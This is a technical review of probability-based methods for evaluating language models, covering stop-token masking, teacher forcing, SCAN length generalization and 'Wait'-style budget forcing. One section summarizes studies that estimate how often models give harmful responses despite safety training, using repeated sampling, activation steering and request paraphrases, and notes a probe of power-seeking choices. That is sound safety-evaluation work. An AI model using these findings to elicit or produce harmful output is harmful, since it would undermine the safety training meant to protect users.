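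For early stopping, it matters what holds the rest of the probability at the obstacle. If s is the stop probability there, the bits of the correct token split into two parts:

−log₂ p = −log₂(1 − s) − log₂(p / (1 − s))

The first term measures how improbable it is that the model continues, and the second measures how improbable the correct word is once it does. Suppose the stop token has probability 0.90 at the third position. Then the stop token accounts for 3.3 of the 4.3 bits, and the choice of word accounts for the other 1.0. Masking the stop token raises the probability of the correct token to 0.5 and that of the whole answer from 0.019 to 0.19, or about one success in five. If a wrong word has the 0.90 instead, the whole answer also has probability 0.019, but masking the stop token doesn't change it.

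Because the total falls with every added token, evaluators often use the average instead. *Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, scores a reference solution by its mean log-probability per token. In the example, the mean is 1.14 bits. An answer whose five tokens each had a probability of 0.455 would get the same mean, even though none of its tokens is less likely than the others, so the separate values are worth keeping.

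The gap between a correct continuation and a wrong one is

log P(correct | question) − log P(wrong | question)

The two continuations might be "Canberra" and "Sydney" for the prompt "The capital of Australia is". For questions with several options, *Right Direction, Wrong Step* takes the logarithm of the correct option's probability and subtracts the logarithm of the summed probabilities of all the options, which gives the logarithm of the correct option's share. A comparison like this cancels whatever the options have in common, such as the style of the answer, but it also discards the absolute size of their probabilities. If the correct option has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the wrong one 10⁻¹¹, the correct one gets 99% of the share, though the model would practically never write either. A large gap therefore shows that the model can tell the two apart, but the correct option's own probability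 is needed to show whether the model is likely to produce it.

### What teacher forcing gives away

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 at the end of the example apply only after the third token, which the model had a 5% chance of producing. High probabilities late in an answer may show only that the model can continue from a good start.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the same problem in training, drawing on earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan. A model learning to find paths is given the correct beginning of each path, which makes the later steps easy to copy. The hard part is choosing which way to go early on, but the model can get most tokens right by copying, without learning to plan. When it later has to write a path unaided, it is likely to make the wrong choice, and further errors follow.

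An evaluator can change the supplied text to check whether the model is relying on it. Suppose the reference answer is "17 × 24 = 408, and half of that is 204". A high probability for 204 suggests that the model can halve 408, but only the probabilities of the tokens in 408 are evidence of whether it can multiply 17 by 24. If the evaluator replaces 408 with 418 and the model gives 209 the same high probability, it is working from the number it was given.

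### Estimating success on tasks that a model fails

If one in 51 samples would succeed, an evaluator who runs ten will probably see only failures. A low success rate may still matter for dangerous tasks, and researchers have tried to estimate it without waiting for a success. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a series of fallback methods for AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The last method was to measure the teacher-forced probability of the actions in a human-written solution.

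That number is a lower bound on the agent's chance of success, since the agent might also succeed in some other way. The bound can be extremely low. A 1,000-token solution with a typical probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and even an agent that regularly solves the task in its own words could give that solution the same probability.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested two of the other fallbacks on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. The milestone method splits a task into stages, measures the success rate of each stage with the earlier stages already complete, and multiplies the rates. They compared its estimates with 100 full runs per task. When they counted a run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence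 interval for one task. When they graded only the final answer, as a real evaluation normally would, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it because agents had found solutions that skipped or reordered the milestones.

In the other method, expert best-of-N, the agent proposes several next steps and the evaluator ranks them by probability. A human expert takes the highest-ranked step that would make progress. If that step has rank i, the estimate is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even when the expert always accepts the top proposal, the factor is 1/2, so ten easy steps give an estimate of about one in a thousand. The estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates. Højmark and colleagues recommended methods that statisticians use for rare events.

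In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that at least one of a great many prompts will bring out a behavior. For each prompt they measured an elicitation probability, the chance that an output shows the behavior. In most experiments they used the teacher-forced probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, or of a keyword in it. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that exceed a given score is roughly linear in that score. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

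Forecasts of the risk among 90,000 prompts, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. For the single riskiest prompt, the share across all settings was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is useful when the only other evidence is a series of failures. The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the test, and they assume that later users will send prompts of the same kind.

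Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, objected that a fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful output in general. They instead estimated the probability of any harmful response to a given request, using another model to judge which responses were harmful. As a baseline, they sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training).

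| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B complied in at least one sampled response to most of the requests it refused under greedy decoding, which the greedy output alone would not have shown. But the judge can make mistakes, and with 10,000 responses per request, even rare mistakes would inflate the right-hand column.

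To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful responses common, then sampled from the altered model. They corrected for the change by weighting each response with the ratio

P(response | original model) / P(response | altered model)

and averaging the weights of the harmful ones, with harmless ones counting as zero. The numerator is a teacher-forced probability, because the original model scores a text that it did not write. A harmful response with a probability of 10⁻³ in the altered model and 10⁻⁶ in the original counts as a thousandth of a success. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so that 500 were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They tested only models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, and the method needs access to the model's weights.

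They also found that rewording a request could greatly change the result. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was 5 × 10⁻¹², and the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised it to 1.5 × 10⁻³. A very low probability after one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random prompts cause extremely long outputs, without using token probabilities. It covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method starts with a batch of prompts, keeps those with the longest outputs, generates variations of them, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, and after two rounds 30% of the outputs exceed the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. This resembles the milestone method, but the stages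 are defined by measured length, so no one has to guess the order in which an agent will work. As few as 200 outputs were enough. The estimate applies to an artificial set of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate for ordinary use. Because the method needs only a number computed from each output, it could in principle measure early stops too.

An estimate of a rare event's probability can still be wrong with no sign of error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on transformers of one to four layers, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and wrongly returned zero. A method that recombined pieces of the model's activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. These models are tiny, so the errors may differ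 in size on larger ones, but the results show that an estimate of zero can come from a failed search.

### One answer, many wordings

Jones and colleagues point out that the probability of their fixed sentence excludes other wordings of the same instructions, even one with just two words swapped. The same is true of any reference answer. In the five-token example, 20 equally likely wordings would together have a probability of 0.39, and the model would succeed in about two samples out of five instead of one in 51. To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched for the keyword anywhere in the text. The forecasts remained accurate, but this method took much more computation.

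A model can also appear to choose the wrong option because its probability is split among different wordings of the right answer. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of asking what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. "Whirlpool bath", the correct option, is a rare phrase and can then get less probability than "Puddle".

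Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase:

P(option | question) / P(option | "the answer is:")

Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0001 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral phrase, while "Puddle" has 0.001 and 0.0005. "Puddle" is ten times as probable after the question, but "Whirlpool bath" is 100 times as probable after the question as after the neutral phrase, and "Puddle" only twice. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, revealing a large amount of knowledge that plain probabilities had not shown. The correction is not a safe default, though, because it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier questions of ARC, another science test.

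*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when competition from strings outside the answer options can change the model's choice. It cannot if those strings' total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, the choice cannot change if the top two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 and the outside strings total 0.15, but it could if the options had 0.40 and 0.30 and the outside strings totaled 0.30. As the title suggests, putting more probability on the options doesn't reliably improve the model's choices.

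A high probability for a reference answer therefore shows that the model is likely to write that answer, but a low one may mean only that the model would phrase it differently.

### The first token and the written answer

A common shortcut in multiple-choice tests is to read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly after the question and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. In *"My Answer is C"* (2024), Wang and colleagues reported that this letter can differ from the answer a chat model writes out. For example, suppose a model starts 90% of its responses with "The" and gives A a probability of 0.004 and B 0.001. A is four times as likely as B, but together they account for only half a percent of the probability, and the responses that begin with "The" might mostly give B as the answer.

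Adding up the probabilities of all the letters exposes this case, and an evaluator can then supply an opening such as "The answer is" and read the letters after it. A model that reasons before it answers needs more than that. Its chance of ending on B is

P(B | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) · P(B | question, r)

where the sum runs over every reasoning text r that the model might write. The letters directly after the question correspond to an empty r, which such a model may never produce. Angell and colleagues propose handling these models by sampling the reasoning and the answer together. Jones and colleagues, who read option probabilities to test whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking actions, caution that the results might not reflect its behavior on open-ended prompts.

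### Frequent text, and the case for probabilities

A model can also give an answer a high probability because the words are common. Holtzman and colleagues measured this with a baseline that scores the options without showing the model the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the baseline got 62.2% with a GPT-3 model of 2.7 billion parameters. Since it scores the same two words after the same neutral phrase every time, it must have given the same answer to every question. When the model was shown the passage and question, it got 58.5%. That is worse than the constant answer, but it would look like some reading ability to anyone who compared it only with the 50% expected from coin flips. The baseline takes very little compute, and any claim based on a reference answer or a gap should include it.

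Still, probabilities measure some things better than questions do. Hu and Levy argue this for knowledge of language in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). For example, a model that has learned English agreement will give "The keys to the cabinet are" a higher probability than "The keys to the cabinet is". If an evaluator instead asks which version is grammatical, the model must also understand the question, know what "grammatical" means and answer in the expected form. It can fail at any of these and still use the verb correctly whenever it writes. The two versions differ in one short, common word, so length and rarity explain little of any gap between their probabilities. Matched pairs like this are harder to construct for a long piece of reasoning or a working program.

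Instead of reading token probabilities, evaluators can ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a whole task. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) did this with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which chose 100 mathematical conjectures, of which 87 remained after exclusions, and stated its chance of resolving each. The stated chances were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. The model kept only problems to which it gave at least a 50% chance, so its lower estimates remain untested. A model's internal activations may be a better source. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear classifiers on activations recorded before the model began writing, and used them to predict its success on mathematics and programming problems. The difficulty they measured was specific to each model and differed systematically from human judgments. It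 also varied with the decoding method, so a prediction made for one method may not hold for another.

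## Did small models trained from scratch know more than they wrote?

Evaluators rarely know what a commercial model's training data contained, including whether it had answers as long as the one the model failed to give. Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. On the main task, each question had exactly one correct answer, and the researchers set the maximum output length in training. The models are tiny and long out of date, but these experiments show more clearly than any others which capabilities masking the stop token can reveal and which it can miss.

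### A task with known answers

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands for an imaginary robot. A model reads a command and writes the matching sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. "Jump around left" becomes four such pairs, which turn the robot in a full circle. "Jump around left thrice" becomes 12 pairs, or 24 actions. A command can also join two phrases with "and" or "after".

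The best model trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the others right. The length split is much harder. It trains models on the 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tests them on the remaining 3,920, which need 24 to 48. Lake and Baroni tested many recurrent networks, which write one token at a time while updating an internal state. A small GRU did best on this split, with 20.8% correct. An LSTM, the type that had done best across all their experiments, scored 13.8%, and nearly all its correct answers were among the shortest in the test.

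To test whether early stopping caused the errors, they blocked the stop token until each output reached the correct length. The GRU's score rose to 60.2%, but the LSTM's rose only to 23.6%. Newman and colleagues later quoted the GRU's result but not the LSTM's. The LSTM's result is equally important because most of its answers were still wrong after the same intervention on the same task.

Lake and Baroni also found that, for almost every error, the network gave its own wrong output a higher total probability than the correct one, so greedy decoding had not simply missed a more probable correct output. This doesn't show that the network lacked the content. Every correct output in the test is longer than any training output, and high stop probabilities beyond the training lengths could push its total below the wrong output's, even if the network ranks the right action first among the actions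 at every step.

### Models that never learned to stop

Newman and colleagues tested what happens when a model doesn't have to learn when to stop. They trained two versions of each model, one with a stop token at the end of every training example and one without. The second version can't end its own output, so they scored both with the length oracle, which cut SCAN outputs at the correct length.

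They also made ten new splits with higher cutoffs, where the cutoff is the length of the longest training output. For six of the 11 cutoffs, the table shows the median share of test commands with a completely correct output over five runs.

| Model | Evaluation | 22 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 36 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained with stop token | Stops by itself | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
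| LSTM trained with stop token | Length oracle | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained without stop token | Length oracle | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Transformer trained with stop token | Stops by itself | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Transformer trained with stop token | Length oracle | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Transformer trained without stop token | Length oracle | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

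At cutoff 36, the transformer got nothing right by itself and everything right when forced to continue. Ordinary scoring would have rated it incapable of the task, even though it could write every action.

Masking the stop token raised the score of the LSTM at cutoff 22 by only two points, so an evaluator would reasonably have concluded that it couldn't carry out longer commands. Yet the same architecture, trained on the same commands without a stop token, scored 0.61. Learning to stop had damaged the LSTM's ability to choose the right actions, and masking the token afterwards didn't repair it. When forced to continue, it tended to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones. For a command that involved only walking and turning left, it began to insert jumps. If no other elicitation method would have worked either, that LSTM lacked the capability, even though its architecture and training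 commands were enough to produce it.

Newman and colleagues warn against comparing the scores of models that stop by themselves with those from the length oracle, because the oracle supplies the ending. The transformer's rise from 0.00 to 0.53 at cutoff 22 could therefore come from no longer stopping too early, from no longer having to work out how long the answer is, or both. The two oracle scores for each architecture can be compared, because both versions get the same help.

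### What the correct length gives away

In SCAN, producing the right number of actions is part of the task. The correct output for "look around left thrice" is a left turn followed by a look, repeated 12 times, which makes 24 actions. If the evaluator cuts the output at 24 actions, a model that repeats this pair without ever stopping gets full marks, whether or not it can count to 12.

Newman and colleagues observed that the LSTM trained without a stop token succeeded by repeating its last few actions where necessary, but their examples also show how this can go wrong. The LSTM got "look around left thrice" right but failed on a command that called for a right turn and a jump 12 times, then a left turn and a run 12 times. It wrote the first pair only eight times, then filled the remaining 32 positions by writing the second pair 16 times. Truncation ended the output at the right length, but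 the model had no signal for when to move on from the first phrase.

SCAN's grammar makes it possible to work out how much this could matter at cutoff 22. Of the 3,920 test commands, 3,144 contain at least one 24-action phrase such as "jump around left thrice", which is too long to appear anywhere in training. In 1,512 of these, there is only one such phrase and its actions come last. A model could therefore solve the 776 commands without such a phrase, repeat the final pair until the cut in those 1,512, fail all the rest, and score

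(776 + 1,512) / 3,920 = 58%

The three highest oracle scores at this cutoff are close to that: 58% and 61% for the transformer and LSTM trained without a stop token, and 60.2% for Lake and Baroni's GRU. The match may be a coincidence. Repetition also can't explain every success, because the GRU solved 22.8% of the commands that need 48 actions when given the correct length. These commands all contain two 24-action phrases, so the GRU must sometimes have ended the first one correctly without help. Still, a model could score above 50% at cutoff 22 without predicting where such a phrase ends.

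The transformer's result at cutoff 36 is harder to dismiss, and is strong evidence that early stopping had hidden a real capability. The only commands left in that test need 40 or 48 actions, and each has two long phrases that repeat a pair of actions. The oracle determines where the second phrase ends, but the model still has to end the first phrase after the right number of pairs and switch to the second. The transformer did this with a median score of 1.00.

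That capability is modest, though. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, pointed out that a model can solve much of SCAN by converting one phrase at a time and doing simple counting. When they cut the direct connection that feeds each written action back into the network, a GRU's score on the length split hardly changed, from 18.1% to 17.8%. When they reversed the task, so that the network had to work out the command from the actions, the same cut lowered the score from 17.2% to 2.0%. Good results on SCAN are therefore weak evidence of ability on tasks in which each part of the output depends on what came before.

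### Two failures inside the networks

Newman and colleagues looked for the damage in the models' hidden states. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the states varied most, then plotted the states along them.

In the SCAN LSTM trained with a stop token, the length attractor was a single cluster where the states stayed once stopping was the top prediction. The LSTM trained without the token had no such cluster, and its states kept moving between regions that corresponded to different actions. The researchers also fed the correct actions to the model trained with the token. On one 48-action example, its state didn't reach the cluster until position 33, although the longest training output was 22 actions. They took this as a sign that the model had some ability to continue, which the attractor was suppressing. However, they chose the example by hand, and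 the two plotted directions account for less than 30% of the variation in the states.

The other failure appeared in a simpler task, which used balanced strings of two types of brackets. The LSTM had to predict each next token, which requires remembering which brackets are open and in what order. With brackets nested up to six deep, the training strings had 184 to 228 tokens and the test strings were about ten times as long. The hidden states formed one cluster for each combination of open brackets. In the model trained with a stop token, each cluster was stretched out by position, with early tokens at one end and late tokens at the other. Newman and colleagues call these stretched clusters length manifolds. On the long test strings, the states piled up at the far ends of the clusters or left them, and the predictions got worse.

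They scored this task from token probabilities instead of generated text. Wherever a bracket could close, they added up the probability of all closing brackets and checked whether the correct type had more than 80% of that total. They averaged the results over different distances between the opening and closing bracket. The model trained with a stop token scored 0.68, and the one trained without it scored 0.98. Masking couldn't have removed this difference, because it leaves the ratio between the two closing brackets unchanged. Like the SCAN LSTM at cutoff 22, the model trained with a stop token had become worse at choosing content.

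A follow-up experiment adds evidence that learning where strings end hurt performance. Every training string ended with all its brackets closed, so even the model without a stop token got a hint about length. When Newman and colleagues removed a random number of tokens from the end of each string, the score rose to 1.0 at all three nesting depths they tested.

The hidden states of the models trained without a stop token also contained information about where a string could end, which the models couldn't output. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to predict these points, which occur wherever no bracket is open. On the long strings, the classifier's accuracy was 1.0 for the model with six levels of nesting, compared with 0.95 for the model trained to stop.

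### Translation, where forcing recovered little

The results were less clear for human language. Newman and colleagues trained German–English translation models on sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 tokens and tested them on longer ones. They cut the output at the length that gave the highest BLEU score, considering only lengths within seven tokens of the reference translation's length.

At cutoff 10, forcing raised the LSTM's score on longer sentences from 1.75 to 4.64, and the version trained without a stop token reached 5.14. The LSTM scored 25.25 on sentences no longer than those in its training data. Early stopping explains only a small part of the gap between 1.75 and 25.25, so the model had mostly failed to learn how to translate longer sentences. At cutoff 25, forcing raised its score on longer sentences from 16.19 to 20.34.

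Some of these gains may come from choosing the length in hindsight. At cutoff 10, the oracle added 2.9 points on longer sentences, but it also added 1.2 points on sentences of familiar length, where stopping too early should be less of a problem. The benefit of blocking an early stop could therefore be less than two points.

Training without a stop token also gave no consistent advantage in translation. Newman and colleagues suggest that even without the token, a model can pick up subtler clues to length from natural sentences. They had already removed the final punctuation to limit such clues.

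### Transformers that stop in the right place

*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traced most of the transformer's trouble to how it represents position. The transformers in Newman and colleagues' tests used absolute encoding, which marks each token by its place in the sequence, so a model trained on outputs of up to 22 actions has had no training on the mark for position 30. Relative encoding instead represents how far apart two tokens are, and most of the distances in a longer output also occur in the training data.

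Csordás and colleagues trained transformers with a stop token and let them end their own outputs. With relative encoding, the score was 0.61 at cutoff 26, 0.94 at 32, and 1.00 at every other cutoff from 27 up. The same model with absolute encoding never scored above 0.36. With relative encoding and the same weights in every layer, the score was 1.00 at every cutoff from 26 up. At high cutoffs, changing the architecture achieved without forcing what Newman and colleagues had needed an oracle to achieve.

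At cutoff 22, the model with relative encoding scored only 0.20. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to phrases missing from training. The score fits that explanation, because the 776 test commands that contain none of those phrases make up 19.8% of the test, and a model that solved all of them and no others would score 0.20. Newman and colleagues' forced transformer scored 0.53 on the same split, so it must have solved at least 40% of the commands with a missing phrase. Having the correct length may explain the difference, but the comparison can't prove it because the two transformers also differ in depth and position encoding.

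### Later work on stopping and length

Longer outputs still cause trouble for models trained from scratch. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that transformers trained directly on SCAN failed to generalise across length, while a model designed for this kind of task was nearly perfect. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning beat ordinary fine-tuning on the length split, but accuracy still fell beyond 26 actions. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests binary addition, copying and other tasks at up to three times the training length, and still scores content and ending together, counting an output as correct only if the end token is right too.

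A length oracle, which masks the stop token and cuts the output at the right length, would be useless for some tasks. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) tested an LSTM on strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, it predicted the end correctly for up to 38 a's. Beyond that it predicted the end too soon, by a growing margin. An LSTM can in principle keep an exact count, so the architecture wasn't the obstacle. But a length oracle would do the counting, which is the whole task, so any model that had learned to follow one b with another would get full marks.

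In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) found that what a network writes can be easier to separate from when it stops than Newman and colleagues' results suggest. He trained small networks to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then emit the stop token. In one type of recurrent network, the hidden state tracked how many steps were left. When Dräger altered that state at the boundary between two copies, the otherwise unchanged network stopped one copy early, with the whole output correct for 94.4% of new sequences.

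In a linear state space model, another type of network, adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state could set the number of copies anywhere from one to five. The network had never produced five copies in training, although Dräger had used five-copy targets to find the vector. The method failed at six. It delays the stop token by changing the hidden state that leads to it, without masking anything. Because the sequence always had eight symbols, the experiments can't show whether the networks count copies or single steps.

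It is uncertain how far any of this applies to large pretrained models. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) tested retrieval and copying and found that pretraining made some versions of these tasks easier but left the architecture's limits on length in place. Fine-tuning could remove those limits only by explicitly teaching the model what it lacked. Further training can extend a model's abilities considerably, even without new human-written answers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), small transformers first learned to copy strings of up to 10 characters, then progressed past 120 through repeated rounds of training on their own outputs. An early failure at length 120 would therefore have been an accurate measure of what the model could do at the time, but weak evidence of what it could learn.

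Newman and colleagues exposed the damage to the LSTM by comparing it with a matching model trained without a stop token. Someone evaluating a finished assistant usually has no such model, but a developer may have something close. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a base model, the stage before assistant training, that was never trained to predict the end-of-sequence token. On a set of reasoning tasks, it often gave the correct answer and then continued into irrelevant text, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. A developer could roughly reproduce Newman and colleagues' experiment by cutting such outputs at the end of the answer and comparing them with the assistant's forced continuations. However, assistant training changes much more than stopping, so a difference between the two couldn't be attributed to the stop token alone.

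## Does making a reasoning model think longer bring out better answers?

A reasoning model writes out its working, then an end-of-thinking marker, then its answer. Blocking the marker delays the answer rather than lengthening it. In the SCAN experiments, forcing a model to continue could add actions missing from its output. But a reasoning model can already give a complete answer when it stops thinking, so the evaluator wants to know whether more thinking would lead to a better one.

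### Budget forcing and the word "Wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*, a method for controlling how long a model thinks at test time that later tests build on. They applied it to s1-32B, which they made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning. If the model reaches a token limit, the evaluator appends the end-of-thinking marker, and the model then answers. To make the model think longer, the evaluator blocks the marker and inserts the word "Wait" in its place.

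On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US national mathematics competition, extending the thinking raised the score from 50% to 57%. That is 17 correct answers instead of 15, a small basis for a general claim. If exactly two answers changed, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, both would help one time in four.

Changing the training had a larger effect than forcing the model to continue. The models' Hugging Face page lists scores with "Wait" appended up to four times. On the first AIME paper of 2025, s1-32B solved 4 of 15 problems (26.7%). A second version, s1.1-32B, also fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, solved 9 (60.0%) with the same forcing. Forcing s1-32B to continue did not bring out the ability to solve the five additional problems.

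*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the method again and takes its effectiveness as a sign that moving computation from training to search can be worthwhile. The reason the score went up also matters when testing for hidden capability.

### Three explanations of a gain

A model forced to continue may give a right answer that it could also have reached in another ordinary attempt. Suppose it solves a problem in 30 of 100 ordinary attempts. An evaluator who appends "Wait" to a failed attempt and gets the right answer may only have given the model a second try. To check, the evaluator can compare forced and ordinary attempts using the same total number of tokens, such as one forced attempt of 12,000 tokens and three ordinary attempts of 4,000 each. If the ordinary attempts do as well, forcing has not revealed any capability that they would miss.

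The extra tokens may also have given the model more computation. A model does a similar amount of work for each token, so a longer text lets it do more before it commits to an answer, regardless of what the text means. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2025) cites earlier work that added tokens for this purpose. Those models needed training to use the tokens, and one study found this training difficult, so an ordinary model may gain little from them. Replacing the forced text with the same number of meaningless filler tokens would test this.

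Alternatively, the cue word may have prompted the model to check its answer. Muennighoff and colleagues favor this explanation, saying that the extra thinking can lead the model to double-check its answer and often fixes incorrect steps. But "Wait" can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer, because the word implies that something may be wrong. The evaluator should therefore count both the wrong answers that become right and the right answers that become wrong. A cue that corrects ten answers and spoils eight has the same net effect as one that corrects two and spoils none, but it brings out far more correct answers that the model had not given. Comparing different cues with each other and with masking alone would show how much of the effect depends on the word.

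### What the choice of cue changes

Ringel and colleagues made the most direct comparison of cues. They used three small models already trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Each time a model produced the end-of-thinking marker, they replaced it with a cue, up to three times per problem and within a limit of 9,216 tokens. They took the cues "Alternatively", "Hmm" and "Wait" from the work on s1 and added two more, the explicit request "Critique your previous step and try again" and a new token with no meaning in English.

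They made the new token by starting from the internal vector for "Wait" and adjusting it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They changed nothing else in the model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | No forcing | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Request to check | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 83.7 |
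| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 94.9 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9 | 23.5 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 35.7 | 41.3 |

"Wait" helped all three models on GSM8K's school math problems, but only Llama-8B clearly improved on the harder AIME problems. The standard errors are below 0.7 points on GSM8K and below 1 point on AIME.

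The explicit request to check did no better than leaving the model alone. This counts against the simplest version of the checking explanation, in which a model corrects itself because it is told to look again. Checking could still play a role, because the wording of the prompt may matter. A reasoning model often writes "Wait" when it goes back over its work, but a direct order in the middle of its own reasoning is unusual text, and the model may continue poorly from it.

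The learned token is better evidence of hidden capability. It is a single vector, which can hold very little mathematics, yet it raised Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 78.4% to 93.8%, so most of the ability to solve the additional problems must have been in the model already. The result doesn't show whether the token triggers checking, a fresh attempt or something else.

Part of the apparent gain came from formatting, though. The training rewarded both correct answers and putting the answer in a box, a standard format in these tests. When Ringel and colleagues graded Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K with a program that looked for boxed answers, the score was 66.0% without forcing, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the learned token. They then had a second model judge the answers that the program couldn't read, which gave the 78.1%, 80.1% and 83.7% in the table. The learned token's gain fell from 14.8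 points to 5.6, and the effect of "Wait" changed from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 2.1. "Wait" had mostly made the model worse at boxing its answers, which an evaluator using only the program would have mistaken for worse mathematics.

None of these conditions masks the marker and lets the model choose the next word. The differences between cues suggest that masking alone could give very different results from "Wait". With the same insertion rule for every cue, Llama-8B gained 1.4 points on GSM8K with "Alternatively", 6.5 with "Wait" and about 15 with the learned token. If the marker were only masked, the next token after a finished argument might be a line break or a restatement of the conclusion. A gain with "Wait" therefore can't be attributed to masking the marker, and a masked run may show no gain just because it began with a poor first word.

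### When more thinking lowers the score

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, forced the same three models to think for much longer. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking length increased from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. They saw the same rise and fall with every model on GSM8K, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. This fits the results of Ringel and colleagues, whose limit of 9,216 tokens and three cues kept the models from thinking for that long.

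Their curves combine two interventions. They appended "Wait" to make a model think longer than usual and capped its thinking to make it shorter. Some of the rise in the curves could therefore come from cutting the model off less often, which is not evidence that forcing it past its own stopping point helps.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the pattern without any improvement in reasoning. Each "Wait", they argue, makes the model's answers more varied. They illustrate this with answers that lie on a line and follow a bell curve with variance σₐ². The reward is a second bell curve, centered on the best answer, with variance σᵣ². If d is the distance between the two centers and V = σₐ² + σᵣ², the expected reward is

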